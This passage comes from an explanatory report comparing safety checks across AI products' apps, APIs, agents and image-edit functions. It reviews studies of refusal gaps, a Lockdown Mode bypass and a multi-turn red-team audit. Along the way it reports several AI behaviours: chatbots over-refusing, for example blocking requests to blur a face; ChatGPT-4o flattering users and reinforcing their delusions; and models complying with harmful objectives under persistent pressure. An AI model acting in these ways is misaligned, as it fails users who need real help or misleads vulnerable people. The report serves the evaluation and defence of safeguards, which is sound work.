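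That could be a habit carried over from text, but it could also be deliberate. To recognize a politician in a finished image, a filter would have to identify a person from their appearance, and Microsoft treats identifying individuals as a separate risk for models that analyze images. Text paths have a similar problem with language, because Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters specifically in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others.

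New features can also arrive before their checks are complete. In Foundry, the guardrails for agents and the scans of tool calls and tool responses are still in preview, Microsoft's label for unfinished features. Two of the 12 risk controls that Microsoft lists do not run on agents, including one that tests whether an answer is supported by its source material. A developer can still add either control to an agent's guardrail and see it in the configuration. The guardrails also cover only agents built in Microsoft's agent service, although customers can register agents from elsewhere in the same control panel. Microsoft describes several of these limits as current or not yet resolved, which fits the explanation that the checks lagged behind the feature. None of this shows that any harm followed.

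Fixes may also cover only some paths. xAI first restricted Grok's reply account and left the standalone service open. Google's update policy has a similar effect across model versions. The company does not update the adjustable filter for released versions, though it may change the filter for future ones. Two apps that use different versions of Gemini may therefore apply different filters even with identical settings. A stable filter would spare developers from unannounced filter changes that alter how their apps behave. Google does not present the policy as a safety measure or a cost saving.

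A provider that protects a product by restricting individual features has to find every feature that needs restricting. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting against data theft, limits or turns off features including live web access, Agent Mode and file downloads, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had bypassed the mode through a function that ChatGPT handled differently from the restricted ones, and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

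### Another model behind the button

Sometimes the path changes which model answers. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has a chat function and a coding agent that works on tasks by itself. According to Virtualization Review's *As with VS Code, Microsoft Foundry Meets Claude on Its Own Terms* (2026), GitHub made Claude Sonnet 4.5 the agent's model on all subscription types in October 2025, whichever model the user had picked for chat. A user who had chosen an OpenAI model for chat would then have encountered refusals trained by OpenAI in chat and by Anthropic in the agent.

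GitHub did not necessarily hide this, and nothing in the example suggests that either model was less safe. It is well established that GitHub made this product decision at the time. It is much harder to know how often products switch models without telling users, because users can detect a switch only if the product names the model or the answers differ noticeably.

### What checking every path costs

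Every check takes time, and users notice the delay in a chat. Many apps stream a model's reply, displaying it a few characters at a time as the model produces it. But an output classifier may need to see a whole passage before it can judge it, because text that begins like a chemistry lesson may become harmful later.

By default, Azure holds back each chunk of text until it has been checked, so the user sees only text that has passed the filter, but it arrives in bursts. A developer can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which shows the text immediately while the check runs alongside. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, users may then see harmful passages that the default mode would have blocked. The warning follows within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, or roughly 150 to 200 English words, and the app then has to remove text the user may already have read.

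Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster mode for uses such as internal programming tools. In practice, developers may choose the faster mode simply to make text display more smoothly. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting guide from AI SDK, offers the asynchronous filter as a remedy that some users have reported for slow, choppy text. A developer who followed this advice would also be changing a safeguard. The guide shows that developers have this reason to switch, but not how many do.

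Images pose the same difficulty. OpenAI's image interfaces can send up to three partial versions of an image before the final one. A provider that wants to check everything the user sees must also check these partial versions, which may not yet show the detail that would make the image harmful.

Partial checking can also save time. AWS originally applied a guardrail to both inputs and outputs by default, but later let customers choose just one. Enterprise AI World presents this as a way to improve response times. Filtering can also cost money. On the older Foundry portal, Microsoft may bill separately for it, and charges for the check even when the filter blocks the content.

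Privacy commitments create a harder problem, especially for monitoring that works across many requests. A bank may not want an AI company to keep its customers' messages, but a provider that keeps nothing can't search a month of requests for a pattern of abuse. Microsoft says it does not store prompts or completions for content filtering. A filter can still judge each message as it passes without storing it, but it can't connect requests that each look harmless and arrive days apart.

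AWS's terms show how a provider can negotiate how much customer traffic it keeps for monitoring. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask it to keep nothing. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic under a 30-day rule, except for customers in a special program that exempts them until December 31, 2026. After that, the rule will cover their traffic too, although AWS plans to let them hold the encryption keys and supply the storage. Until the exemption ends, the same request to the same Claude model can be monitored differently depending on which customer sends it.

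Customers may also leave a path because of how it handles flagged content. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's safety review could take flagged data outside Azure even when Claude ran on Azure's infrastructure. It quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow the use of Anthropic's models through Foundry because of the data arrangements. The service also had no European data zone at the time, which may have influenced the bank's decision. According to Anthropic's current documentation, flagged content from Azure-hosted deployments stays on Azure, and only data without prompts or replies, such as classifier scores, goes to Anthropic's own systems. The arrangement may have changed since July, or the two descriptions may refer to different stages of the review.

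Latency and privacy concerns help explain uneven checking, but they affect some safeguards more than others. Filtering a short prompt adds little delay and needs no stored record. Checking a long streamed reply adds much more delay, and detecting a pattern across weeks requires stored records. If either concern were the main reason for a difference between paths, we would expect to see that difference mostly in output filters and monitoring, so a missing prompt filter needs another explanation.

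### Why outsiders can rarely identify the cause

Suppose a request for an image succeeds in ChatGPT and fails on the API. The provider may have set a stricter threshold on the API. The chat model may have reworded the request before it reached the image model. The two paths may run different versions, or the API may have produced a worse picture on that attempt. In all four cases, the tester would see one image and one error message.

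Error messages narrow the possible explanations only a little. When OpenAI's API blocks an image, it may report a broad category, such as violence, and whether the block came at the input or output stage, but not the classifier's internal labels or scores. An output block means the request passed the first check, but it doesn't show whether the filter was too strict or the picture was bad, which is what puzzled the developer in *API Issue*. Sometimes the API reports the stage as "unknown". Google's cloud platform likewise has codes for an unspecified reason and for all other reasons.

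Google gives more detail when a filter is on, including scores for the probability and severity of each type of harm. For recent models the filter is off by default, and Google then returns none of this data, so outsiders testing the default path have the least information to explain their results. Providers may have a legitimate reason to withhold the scores, since the scores would help people adjust a harmful request until it passed.

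Repeating a request many times can show whether chance explains a difference between paths, and published settings can sometimes confirm that the provider intended it. Without such a setting, a deliberate omission and an oversight produce the same behavior. A tester would need at least the exact model version on each path and a record of which checks ran to tell whether a filter or the model caused the difference. They would also need the provider's internal discussions to tell whether it was a decision or a mistake.

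## How different are chat apps and APIs in practice?

In 2026, three research teams published comparisons of how a company's chat app and its API responded to the same sensitive requests. The app was usually stricter, but the difference ranged from very large to barely visible, and with Google's Gemini it often vanished or reversed. None of the teams could see every safeguard on either path, so their results are better evidence that the paths differ than of why.

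### Thirty questions about suicide

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, tested five chatbots between March 9 and 11, 2026. They sent each chatbot 30 questions, 100 times each through the API and 100 times each through the consumer app, and collected 30,000 responses. They reached the app through each chatbot's public website, with memory and personalization suppressed where possible, and used no system prompt on the API. Thirteen mental health clinicians had earlier rated the risk of answering each question directly, from very low for questions about national statistics to very high for questions about lethality.

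The researchers counted how many responses were direct, meaning they gave specific information or guidance on the question. Refusals, generic safety messages and responses that only redirected the user counted as nondirect. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, sorted the responses without being told which chatbot or path had produced them. Its labels matched those of human coders on 289 of 300 sampled responses, but on only 54 of 60 for high-risk questions.

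The chatbots gave direct responses 77.4% of the time by API and 62.2% of the time in the apps. They answered nearly all the low-risk questions on both paths, so most of the difference came from the riskier ones. The rate of direct responses was 80.1% by API and 48.4% by app for high-risk questions, and 24.8% and 4.6% for very-high-risk questions. The table, calculated from the published counts for each question, shows how much the chatbots varied.

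| Chatbot | Direct, all questions, API | Direct, all questions, app | Direct, very high risk, API (of 600) | Direct, very high risk, app (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.7% | 62.5% | 1 | 35 |
| Claude | 87.5% | 68.8% | 289 | 0 |
| Gemini | 71.0% | 76.7% | 95 | 86 |
| Grok | 81.7% | 47.3% | 258 | 16 |
| Llama | 80.0% | 55.5% | 100 | 1 |

Claude and Grok gave 547 of the 743 direct answers to very-high-risk questions through the APIs, so the API average for those questions mostly reflects these two. Gemini's app answered directly more often than its API. ChatGPT's app was slightly stricter than its API overall, but it gave 35 direct answers to very-high-risk questions, while the API gave one.

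Three of the six very-high-risk questions asked outright for help in making an attempt succeed. They got three direct answers in 3,000 tries, all from Gemini's app. The API tests had no system prompt and no app around the model, so trained refusal probably explains much of this low rate. The gap between apps and APIs appeared on the other three questions, which could be read as requests for facts.

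### Why the same data give odds ratios of 0.48 and 0.09

Cantor and colleagues report that the odds of a direct response were 0.09 times as high in apps as in APIs. The totals show a much smaller difference. The apps produced 9,325 direct and 5,675 nondirect responses, for odds of 1.64 direct responses to each nondirect one. The APIs produced 11,609 and 3,391, for odds of 3.42. The odds in apps were therefore 0.48 times those in APIs.

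Both calculations are correct. The 0.48 comes from pooling all the questions, while the 0.09 comes from a regression that compares the paths within each question. Nine of the 30 questions got the same result on both paths, because every chatbot always answered seven of them and never answered the other two. Those nine contain no information about how the paths differ, but they add 3,500 direct and 1,000 nondirect responses to each path's total, which pulls the pooled ratio toward 1.

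Combining questions can change an odds ratio substantially even when no chatbot changes its behavior. On one very-high-risk question, the APIs gave 396 direct answers out of 500 and the apps gave 125, an odds ratio of 0.09 for apps relative to APIs. Adding a question that every chatbot answered directly every time brings the totals to 896 and 625 out of 1,000 and raises the ratio to 0.19. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios noncollapsibility.

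The regression gives each question its own baseline (a random intercept) and adjusts for the chatbot and the risk level. Separating the questions matters most here. Combining the published counts question by question with the standard Mantel-Haenszel method, without adjusting for anything else, gives an odds ratio of about 0.12. Adjusting for the chatbot as well would probably lower it somewhat.

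The main regression estimates a single odds ratio for the effect of the path across all chatbots, even though Claude's app was far stricter than its API and Gemini's app was looser. When the researchers added a term that let this effect vary by chatbot, the app's odds ratio was 0.01 for Claude and above 1 for Gemini. The confidence interval around the main figure, 0.08 to 0.10, is narrow because each question was repeated 100 times on each path. These repeats show how consistently a chatbot handles the 30 questions tested, but they give little evidence of how it would handle others.

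Across all questions, the apps were about a fifth less likely than the APIs to give a direct response. For very-high-risk questions, they were about five times less likely. These two comparisons are easier to use than either odds ratio, and the odds ratio of 0.09 does not mean that the apps were eleven times less likely to answer.

### A direct answer can be the right one

Grok's app gave no direct answers in 200 attempts at two questions in which someone says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, while its API answered directly all 200 times. This makes the app look safer in the headline percentages, but some of the difference may be over-refusal, because giving the person a crisis line and urging them to call is a direct answer, and a good one. A nondirect response can still mention a helpline, so the app may still have given users some help. Other nondirect responses have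 little to do with safety, such as a published example that cheerfully apologizes because a search found nothing.

The APIs gave 2,284 more direct answers than the apps. Of these, 1,305 (57%) were to questions about lethality, which Cantor and colleagues consider the main safety concern. Another 491 were to questions about access to means, 469 to requests for advice or support, and 19 to questions about statistics and policy. More than half of the gap therefore comes from questions where a direct answer is most likely to do harm, though a fifth comes from requests where one may well help. Among direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions, 73.9% in the apps and 64.4% through the APIs also referred the user to a crisis service or a professional. The researchers did not rate how harmful each answer was.

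A cloud company's filters may also have affected some of the API results. The researchers reached Claude and Llama through AWS's Bedrock, and ChatGPT's model and Grok through Microsoft's Azure. They compared a subset of Bedrock's responses with those from Anthropic's own API to rule out added filtering, but they report no similar check for Azure, which applies a self-harm filter to OpenAI's models by default. That filter might partly explain why ChatGPT's model gave only one direct answer to a very-high-risk question by API. Grok gave 258 such answers through Azure, so if a filter was applied to it too, many answers got past it.

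### When the user keeps trying

Single-question tests show what a curious or distressed person might receive. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) simulated a determined user instead. Their team at McGill University chose ten harmful objectives from six categories in a proposed Canadian law, Bill C-34, including hatred, terrorism and the cyberbullying of children. An open-source language model played the user and pursued each objective for up to 20 turns, three times in English and three times in French. That made 60 runs for each product on each path. The team tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the app and the API, but tested Meta AI only in its app because Meta offered no public API at the time. There were 420 runs in total.

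A second open-source model scored every reply from 0 to 1. Refusals scored 0. The model rated each other reply from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was and again for how specific it was, and a formula combined the two ratings into the score. A run counted as a success for the attacker once a reply reached 0.75, which takes two ratings of 4, or a 5 and a 3. The attacker succeeded in 145 runs, or 35%.

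| Product | Model on the API | Model in the app | Attacker's success, API | Attacker's success, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not tested | Unknown | Not tested | 5% |

ChatGPT shows the largest gap between app and API, and there are several possible explanations. The app mostly gave the team's free account a smaller model than the one they tested by API, and occasionally a more powerful one. The app may have had better safeguards. The smaller model may have refused more often, or it may have written vaguer text, which would score lower even if the vagueness was not intended as a safeguard. The team saw no block in the app and concluded that they could not separate the effect of the product's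 protections from the effect of the choice of model.

The gap, whatever its cause, varied by subject. The simulated user got help with making nonconsensual intimate images in all six runs on each path. For cyberbullying, it succeeded in all six runs by API and four of six in the app. Most of the difference came from the other four categories, where it succeeded in 25 of 48 runs by API and 13 of 48 in the app.

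Gemini and Claude each had three more successes in the app than through the API, in 60 runs. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of three, but it is a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's gap of 14. All four successes in Claude's app involved help with intimate images, for which the audit requested pointers to tools, not pictures.

Claude is also the only product for which the team used the same named model in the app and the API. It refused nearly everything on both, as one would expect if the protection came mainly from trained refusal. Because so few requests got through the API, the comparison could show little benefit from the app's own checks.

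Meta AI's app cut off 87% of the runs with a hard block, often at the opening message, which was harmless by design, and it sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Blocking conversations this early also stops attackers, so the 5% is real. But the audit did not measure over-refusal, and a person with an innocent question on the same subject might have been blocked too. There is also no API result for Meta AI, so its app and API cannot be compared.

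Repeated runs often gave different results. The team grouped its runs by objective, language, product and path, with up to three runs in each group. In half of Gemini's groups and 35% of ChatGPT's, the attacker succeeded at least once and failed at least once. A tester who tried each path only once could easily miss a real gap between paths or report a false one.

### A hundred statements and judges who disagree

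In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether the app gives more guarded replies than the API, even when neither refuses. In one week of October 2025, they sent 100 statements and questions about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the app and the API, collecting one reply each time, 400 in all. Several judges then compared each pair of replies and decided which was more moderated, a term that covers refusals, evasions and heavy disclaimers.

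| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators, working together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The app comes out stricter than the API in every row, and Lipphardt and colleagues treat this as confirmation from independent judges. But the size of the difference depends almost entirely on who is judging. The human annotators saw the app as stricter in nine of 200 pairs and the API as stricter in five. A fair coin tossed 14 times splits at least that unevenly about four times in ten. GPT-4o judged the app stricter only moderately more often than the API, so most of the evidence for a large gap comes from Claude Haiku's judgments.

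The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the humans and the language models on which reply was more moderated ranged from 0.04 to 0.24. It was only slightly higher between the two language models, at 0.17 and 0.28. For ChatGPT, the humans and Claude Haiku gave the same verdict on only 14 of the 100 pairs.

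More than half of the sharpest disagreements between judges involved replies that combined real information with warnings, which one judge might count as moderation and another as politeness. Length may have made this worse. ChatGPT's replies averaged 2,752 characters in the app and 1,389 through the API, so the app's replies had more room for warnings. A judge that treated every warning as moderation would then find the app much stricter, even if it gave the user just as much information.

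The team also used a classifier that labels each reply without comparing it to another. It labeled 82% of app replies and 58% of API replies as moderated, but this gap comes entirely from ChatGPT, where it flagged 86% of app replies and 26% of API replies. Gemini had a smaller gap in the opposite direction, with 78% flagged in the app and 89% through the API. The pooled figures are therefore weaker support for the main finding than they appear to be.

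Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues had built this classifier for a larger study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. Most of its training examples were ChatGPT replies, labeled as moderated if the prompt was offensive and unmoderated if it was harmless. It could therefore have partly learned to recognize sensitive subjects instead of guarded answers. That can't explain the gap between ChatGPT's two paths, since both received the same statements, and in the larger study the classifier flagged only 13% of replies from a model without guardrails. But the classifier might respond to style or length, which differed considerably between the paths.

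The researchers also put a short instruction in the system prompt on the API, but had to paste it in front of each statement in the app. A model may give a system prompt more weight than the same words in a user's message. The study included no harmless statements, so it can't show whether either path was overly cautious.

### The same model on a local server

In their larger study, the same researchers compared DeepSeek's API with a copy of its V3 model that they ran on their own machines, without any of the company's surrounding software. They could do this because DeepSeek lets anyone download V3, whereas the same comparison is impossible with ChatGPT or Claude. It comes closer than any app-versus-API test to separating a model from what its provider adds.

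Outright refusals were about equally common through the API (3.5%) and on the local server (4%). Softer forms of moderation, such as evasive or partial answers, appeared in 26.8% of API replies and 23.2% of local ones. The difference was larger for statements about religion in China, where the overall moderation rate was 41.4% through the API and about 24% locally.

The study's detailed results and the accompanying explanation both indicate that DeepSeek moderated more through the API than when run locally. The abstract and conclusion state the opposite, probably by mistake. The API figures also average over 12 countries, while the local model ran in one place, and location changed the replies of some other models in the study. The overall gap of 3.6 points is therefore modest evidence that an API can add its own moderation. If it does, API tests don't show how the bare model behaves.

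### What else changes along with the path

A clean comparison would change only the path. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) came closest to that in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, though they mostly studied ordinary ability. The Stanford team gave seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same test questions in the app and by API, five times each. They submitted each question to both paths within seconds of each other, opened a fresh browser for every app query, and turned off memory and, where they could, tools such as web search. They also stripped the formatting from the apps' answers before scoring them.

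Answers through the API were still 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average, and all seven systems did worse in the app. Answers in the app also varied more from one attempt to the next. The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points better on it through the API than in the app. If two paths give different answers to school mathematics and logic puzzles, something other than safeguards differs between them, and it could also explain part of a difference in refusals.

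The system prompt is an obvious possible cause. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts to their API requests, the API's answers became about as variable as the app's, but the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (This average counts gaps in both directions as positive, so it is larger than the 3.4 points above.) Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference to accuracy. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the test doesn't rule out system prompts as a cause. But it shows that researchers can't reproduce the app through the API by adjusting the available settings.

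The model is the hardest thing to hold constant. Wang and colleagues matched models by name but could not verify that both paths ran the same version. They used paid accounts, whereas the McGill team's free ChatGPT account received a different model from the one they had tested by API. Steel and colleagues reached all their APIs through a broker, OpenRouter, which may pass a request to the original company or to another host. Many developers use such brokers, so the results are realistic for them, but they do not strictly compare a company's own app with its own API.

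Time matters as well, because providers update models without notice. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the app and the API in 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, in which another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They used API versions that OpenAI's documentation presents as a way to evaluate the app's models, so they had reason to expect a match. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions, through the API as in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved worse in the app, but by a smaller margin. When the researchers tested the same API model again two months later, its behavior had completely reversed.

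The McGill team ran into the same problem when Google released a new Gemini model during the audit. When they repeated the API tests on it, the overall success rate rose only slightly, from 58% to 62%. But successful attempts to obtain self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, while successful cyberbullying requests rose from one of six to all six. Two paths with identical filters could therefore show large gaps, in opposite directions for different types of content, if they ran neighboring versions of Gemini.

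Outside researchers can reduce these problems but can't remove them without the providers' help. Some providers have begun to help. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce announced a large evaluation of how AI models respond to people in mental health crises. For this evaluation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access to study how their APIs differ from their apps.

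### Reading the three comparisons together

| | Cantor and colleagues | Steel and colleagues | Lipphardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 30 suicide-related questions, one message each | 10 harmful objectives, up to 20 turns each | 100 sensitive statements, one message each |
| Products tested on both paths | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | ChatGPT, Gemini |
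| Attempts per path | 100 per question | 3 per objective in each of two languages | 1 per statement |
| What they counted | Direct answers | Detailed compliance with a harmful objective | Which reply was more moderated |
| Main result | 77.4% by API, 62.2% by app | ChatGPT 62% by API, 38% by app; Gemini and Claude slightly higher by app | Humans: app stricter in 9 pairs of 200, API stricter in 5 |
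| Largest doubt | Direct is not the same as harmful | Different models in the ChatGPT and Gemini apps | Judges rarely agreed |

The clearest single result comes from Claude in the suicide study, where its API answered one very-high-risk question directly 100 times out of 100 and its app never did. Neither chance nor an occasional sorting error can explain this difference, and the check against Anthropic's own API makes a cloud filter an unlikely cause. For at least some models and some questions, whether the user gets an answer depends on the path.

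Gemini is the most consistent exception to the rule that apps are stricter than APIs. Its app was looser than its API in the suicide study and no stricter in the McGill audit, and the classifier in *Dual Standards* flagged its app less often than its API. The other judges in that study leaned the opposite way, though the humans did so only slightly. The three teams tested different versions of Gemini over about eight months, so a quirk of one release is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

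The studies don't support a ranking of companies, because Claude's API was the most willing to answer in one study and the most resistant in another. The first team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with single questions and counted any specific answer. The second tested the smaller Haiku 4.5 with persistent pressure and counted only detailed compliance with a harmful objective. The same model can state a fact that a clinician would want withheld and still refuse to help plan an attack.

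The studies also don't show how much of each difference is an enforcement gap, because outside tests don't reveal which rules a provider meant to apply on both paths. Anthropic discloses that its apps use system prompts that API requests lack. But neither the published prompts nor 30,000 responses can establish whether it also meant Claude to answer those very-high-risk questions for developers.

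## Does an approved image stay safe when it is edited?

Comparing a chat app with an API means sending the same text to both. An edit request also includes an image, which may have already passed a check when the user uploaded it or the product generated it. A designer might therefore assume that the edited image needs no check if the original image and the edit instruction each passed one.

Any product that filters uploads and instructions but displays the model's output unchecked assumes in practice that an approved image stays safe when it is edited. No provider discussed here states this as a rule, and OpenAI's image system does check its results. The assumption is wrong because harmless parts can combine into something harmful, and because the earlier check may not have covered the risks that matter in the edited image.

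### Two permitted parts, one forbidden whole

A user might upload a news photograph of a politician at a rally, holding a sign that reads "Save our library". An image filter passes it because it shows a public figure at a public event. The user then asks for the sign to read "Close our library". A text filter passes the request because it contains a lawful opinion about a local service and names nobody. The edited picture shows a real politician campaigning for something she opposes, which a rule against fabricated depictions of real people, such as OpenAI's, would forbid.

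Neither filter made a mistake, because the problem appears only when the picture and the instruction are combined, as with the footballer's energy drink. Making either filter stricter would be a poor remedy. The image filter would have to block photographs of politicians, or the prompt filter would have to block requests to change the wording on signs, including a baker's request to update a price. A prompt-only check for deceptive pictures of political candidates, like Azure's, would miss this edit because the instruction doesn't mention a candidate.

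A check on the finished picture is more useful, but it may still miss this edit, because a real photograph of the politician holding the second sign would look the same. To detect the fabrication, the check also needs the original photograph or the instruction.

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with human experts on 229 edited images. The judge and the experts agreed on 93.0% of the images when they took the user's intention into account, but on only 79.9% when they considered the picture alone. For images generated from text, the corresponding figures were 92.3% and 92.8%. Knowing the request therefore matters more for edits, probably because many edits are small. In the paper's example, making someone look injured may change only a few details.

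An image check, even an imperfect one, catches many violations that a prompt check misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of 3,112 images generated from prompts designed to produce forbidden content. OpenAI's grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of those, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. Adding the image check to the prompt check would have cut the number of forbidden images reaching the user from 156 to 27. In a second mode, where the model reasons before drawing and makes fewer forbidden images, the prompt check caught less than half of them. These figures don't separate edits from new images, but they show that a prompt can pass its check even when the resulting image breaks the rules.

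### An approval given for another purpose

Suppose an upload filter gives each photograph a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5, while the edit function is supposed to block anything above 0.3. A photograph that scores 0.4 passes the first check but would fail the second. If the edit function accepts the upload filter's approval, it applies the looser limit, even though nobody chose that limit for edits.

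The two checks may also have different purposes. A filter that looks only for child sexual abuse material will approve almost every photograph of a politician, but that doesn't indicate whether a later edit is deceptive. A social network may allow a holiday photograph in swimwear because the owner chose to post it, but that doesn't make it suitable for a stranger to edit. Many of the Grok edits began with photographs that people had posted openly on X.

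Whether an image counts as safe can depend heavily on the policy applied. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label one set of images under five written policies. None of the images were unsafe under the most permissive policy, while 59% were unsafe under the strictest. Real providers' policies probably differ less, because the researchers made the policies at both ends deliberately odd. The strictest, for example, prohibits any picture of a kiss. Still, an approval is hard to interpret without a record of the policy used.

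The same researchers made half of their images by using an editing model to turn each unsafe picture into a nearly identical safe one. In some cases they replaced a weapon with a camera and left the rest of the scene unchanged. A single local edit was enough to make the picture comply with the rule, and an edit in the opposite direction could make an approved picture break it.

### What EditSafetyBench tested

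If an edit function relies on approved starting images, something has to check those images. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting image affects the safety decision. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, has 660 images from an existing collection. For each of 11 risk categories, such as violence, hate and political content, they chose 30 safe images and 30 unsafe ones, half made by people and half by AI. To avoid borderline cases, they scored every candidate with OpenAI's moderation tool and chose the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe images with the highest.

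They then paired every image with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral requests to improve the quality, adjust the brightness or crop the picture. Three were meant to reduce risk, for example by blurring sensitive details. The last three were explicit requests for something unsafe, and they withheld the wording of these from the published paper. Because every image had the same instructions, any difference between safe and unsafe images must come from the pictures.

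This produced 5,940 pairs, which the researchers sent to four systems with default settings. They used APIs for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen image editor, and ran an open version of the Qwen model on their own machines. They counted a request as blocked if the system refused it or returned a persistent error.

Gemini blocked 87.1% of the openly unsafe instructions and 24.2% of the neutral edits to unsafe images. GPT blocked 81.6% and 22.4%, respectively. The table gives the share of requests blocked in each combination, calculated from the published rates of allowed requests.

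| Starting image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen by API | Qwen run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe | Openly unsafe | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe | Openly unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

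For Gemini and GPT, whether an edit is blocked depends mostly on the wording of the instruction. With a safe image, changing the instruction from neutral to openly unsafe raises the share of edits blocked by about 75 percentage points. With a neutral instruction, changing the image from safe to unsafe raises it by about 14 to 16 points. When the instruction is openly unsafe, the image makes almost no difference.

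The paper's title is still too strong, because the image did affect what both systems blocked. Gemini blocked neutral edits more than twice as often when the image was unsafe, and GPT more than three times as often. Yang and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's moderation tool gave unsafe images with neutral instructions a higher average score (0.195) than safe images with openly unsafe instructions (0.113), although the systems blocked the safe images with unsafe instructions far more often. That argument is partly circular, because the researchers had chosen the unsafe images for their high scores on the same tool.

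Particular words may trigger some blocks. GPT refused every request that used one openly unsafe instruction, to add unsafe elements, but allowed a third of the requests to make unsafe content more prominent, even though the moderation tool had scored the two instructions equally. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT was reacting to a keyword. Alternatively, GPT may have allowed some requests because a safe picture has no unsafe content to emphasize. If so, it should have refused openly unsafe instructions less often overall for safe images than for unsafe ones, but it did not.

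### Which blocks were mistakes?

The low figures for neutral edits are hard to judge because it isn't obvious that a system should refuse to brighten a violent photograph. Yang and colleagues count a refusal as desirable but acknowledge that this is debatable. The violence is already in the picture, and the user may be a journalist preparing it for publication. But improving the quality of a hateful or sexual image could help someone spread it.

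The benchmark's definition of unsafe is also broader than many current rules. It comes from OpenAI's 2022 content policy, whose political category includes politicians, ballot boxes and protests. The researchers read Google's policy as not addressing political content at all, so Gemini may be following Google's rules when it brightens a picture in that category. The 24.2% and 22.4% therefore measure how much the image influenced each system, not the share of violations each one caught.

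Yang and colleagues report average over-refusal rates of 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT, but these include risk-reducing edits to unsafe images. For safe images alone, the rates are about 10.9% and 7.0%. Both systems blocked about a fifth of requests to make an unsafe image safer, which is frustrating for someone trying to blur a face before sharing a picture. Whether those blocks count as over-refusal depends on the provider's rules. For its more recent image models, OpenAI stops generation if any input image violates policy, and it lists no exception for blurring.

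The researchers also tested harmless edits to 200 ordinary photographs unrelated to the risk categories. Gemini blocked 3.6% of these edits and GPT blocked 0.7%. The paper compares these rates with the 14.0% and 11.5%, which exaggerates the difference because those figures include edits to unsafe pictures, while the ordinary photographs were all safe. The correct comparison is with the rates for safe pictures on sensitive subjects, 10.9% and 7.0%. That difference is smaller but still large, which is further evidence that the systems take the image into account.

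GPT's block rate for openly unsafe instructions also changed, from 81.5% on the benchmark's safe images to 68.5% on the ordinary photographs. The subject of the picture therefore affected GPT's response to the same words, even though whether a benchmark picture was safe or unsafe did not. Gemini's block rate was slightly higher on the ordinary photographs, at 88.8% compared with 86.9%.

### The exception for sexual content

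The results for each category combine all nine instructions, three of which were openly unsafe. A system that blocked only those three and ignored the image would allow 66.7% of requests in every category. In the hate category, GPT allowed 65.9% of edits to safe images and 68.1% of edits to unsafe ones, both close to that figure. It also allowed 70.4% of edits to unsafe political images.

Gemini allowed only 34.8% of edits to those same political images. Even if it blocked every openly unsafe instruction, it must also have blocked nearly half of the neutral and risk-reducing ones. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the companies' policies, since the researchers' survey found that OpenAI's policy covers political content and Google's does not.

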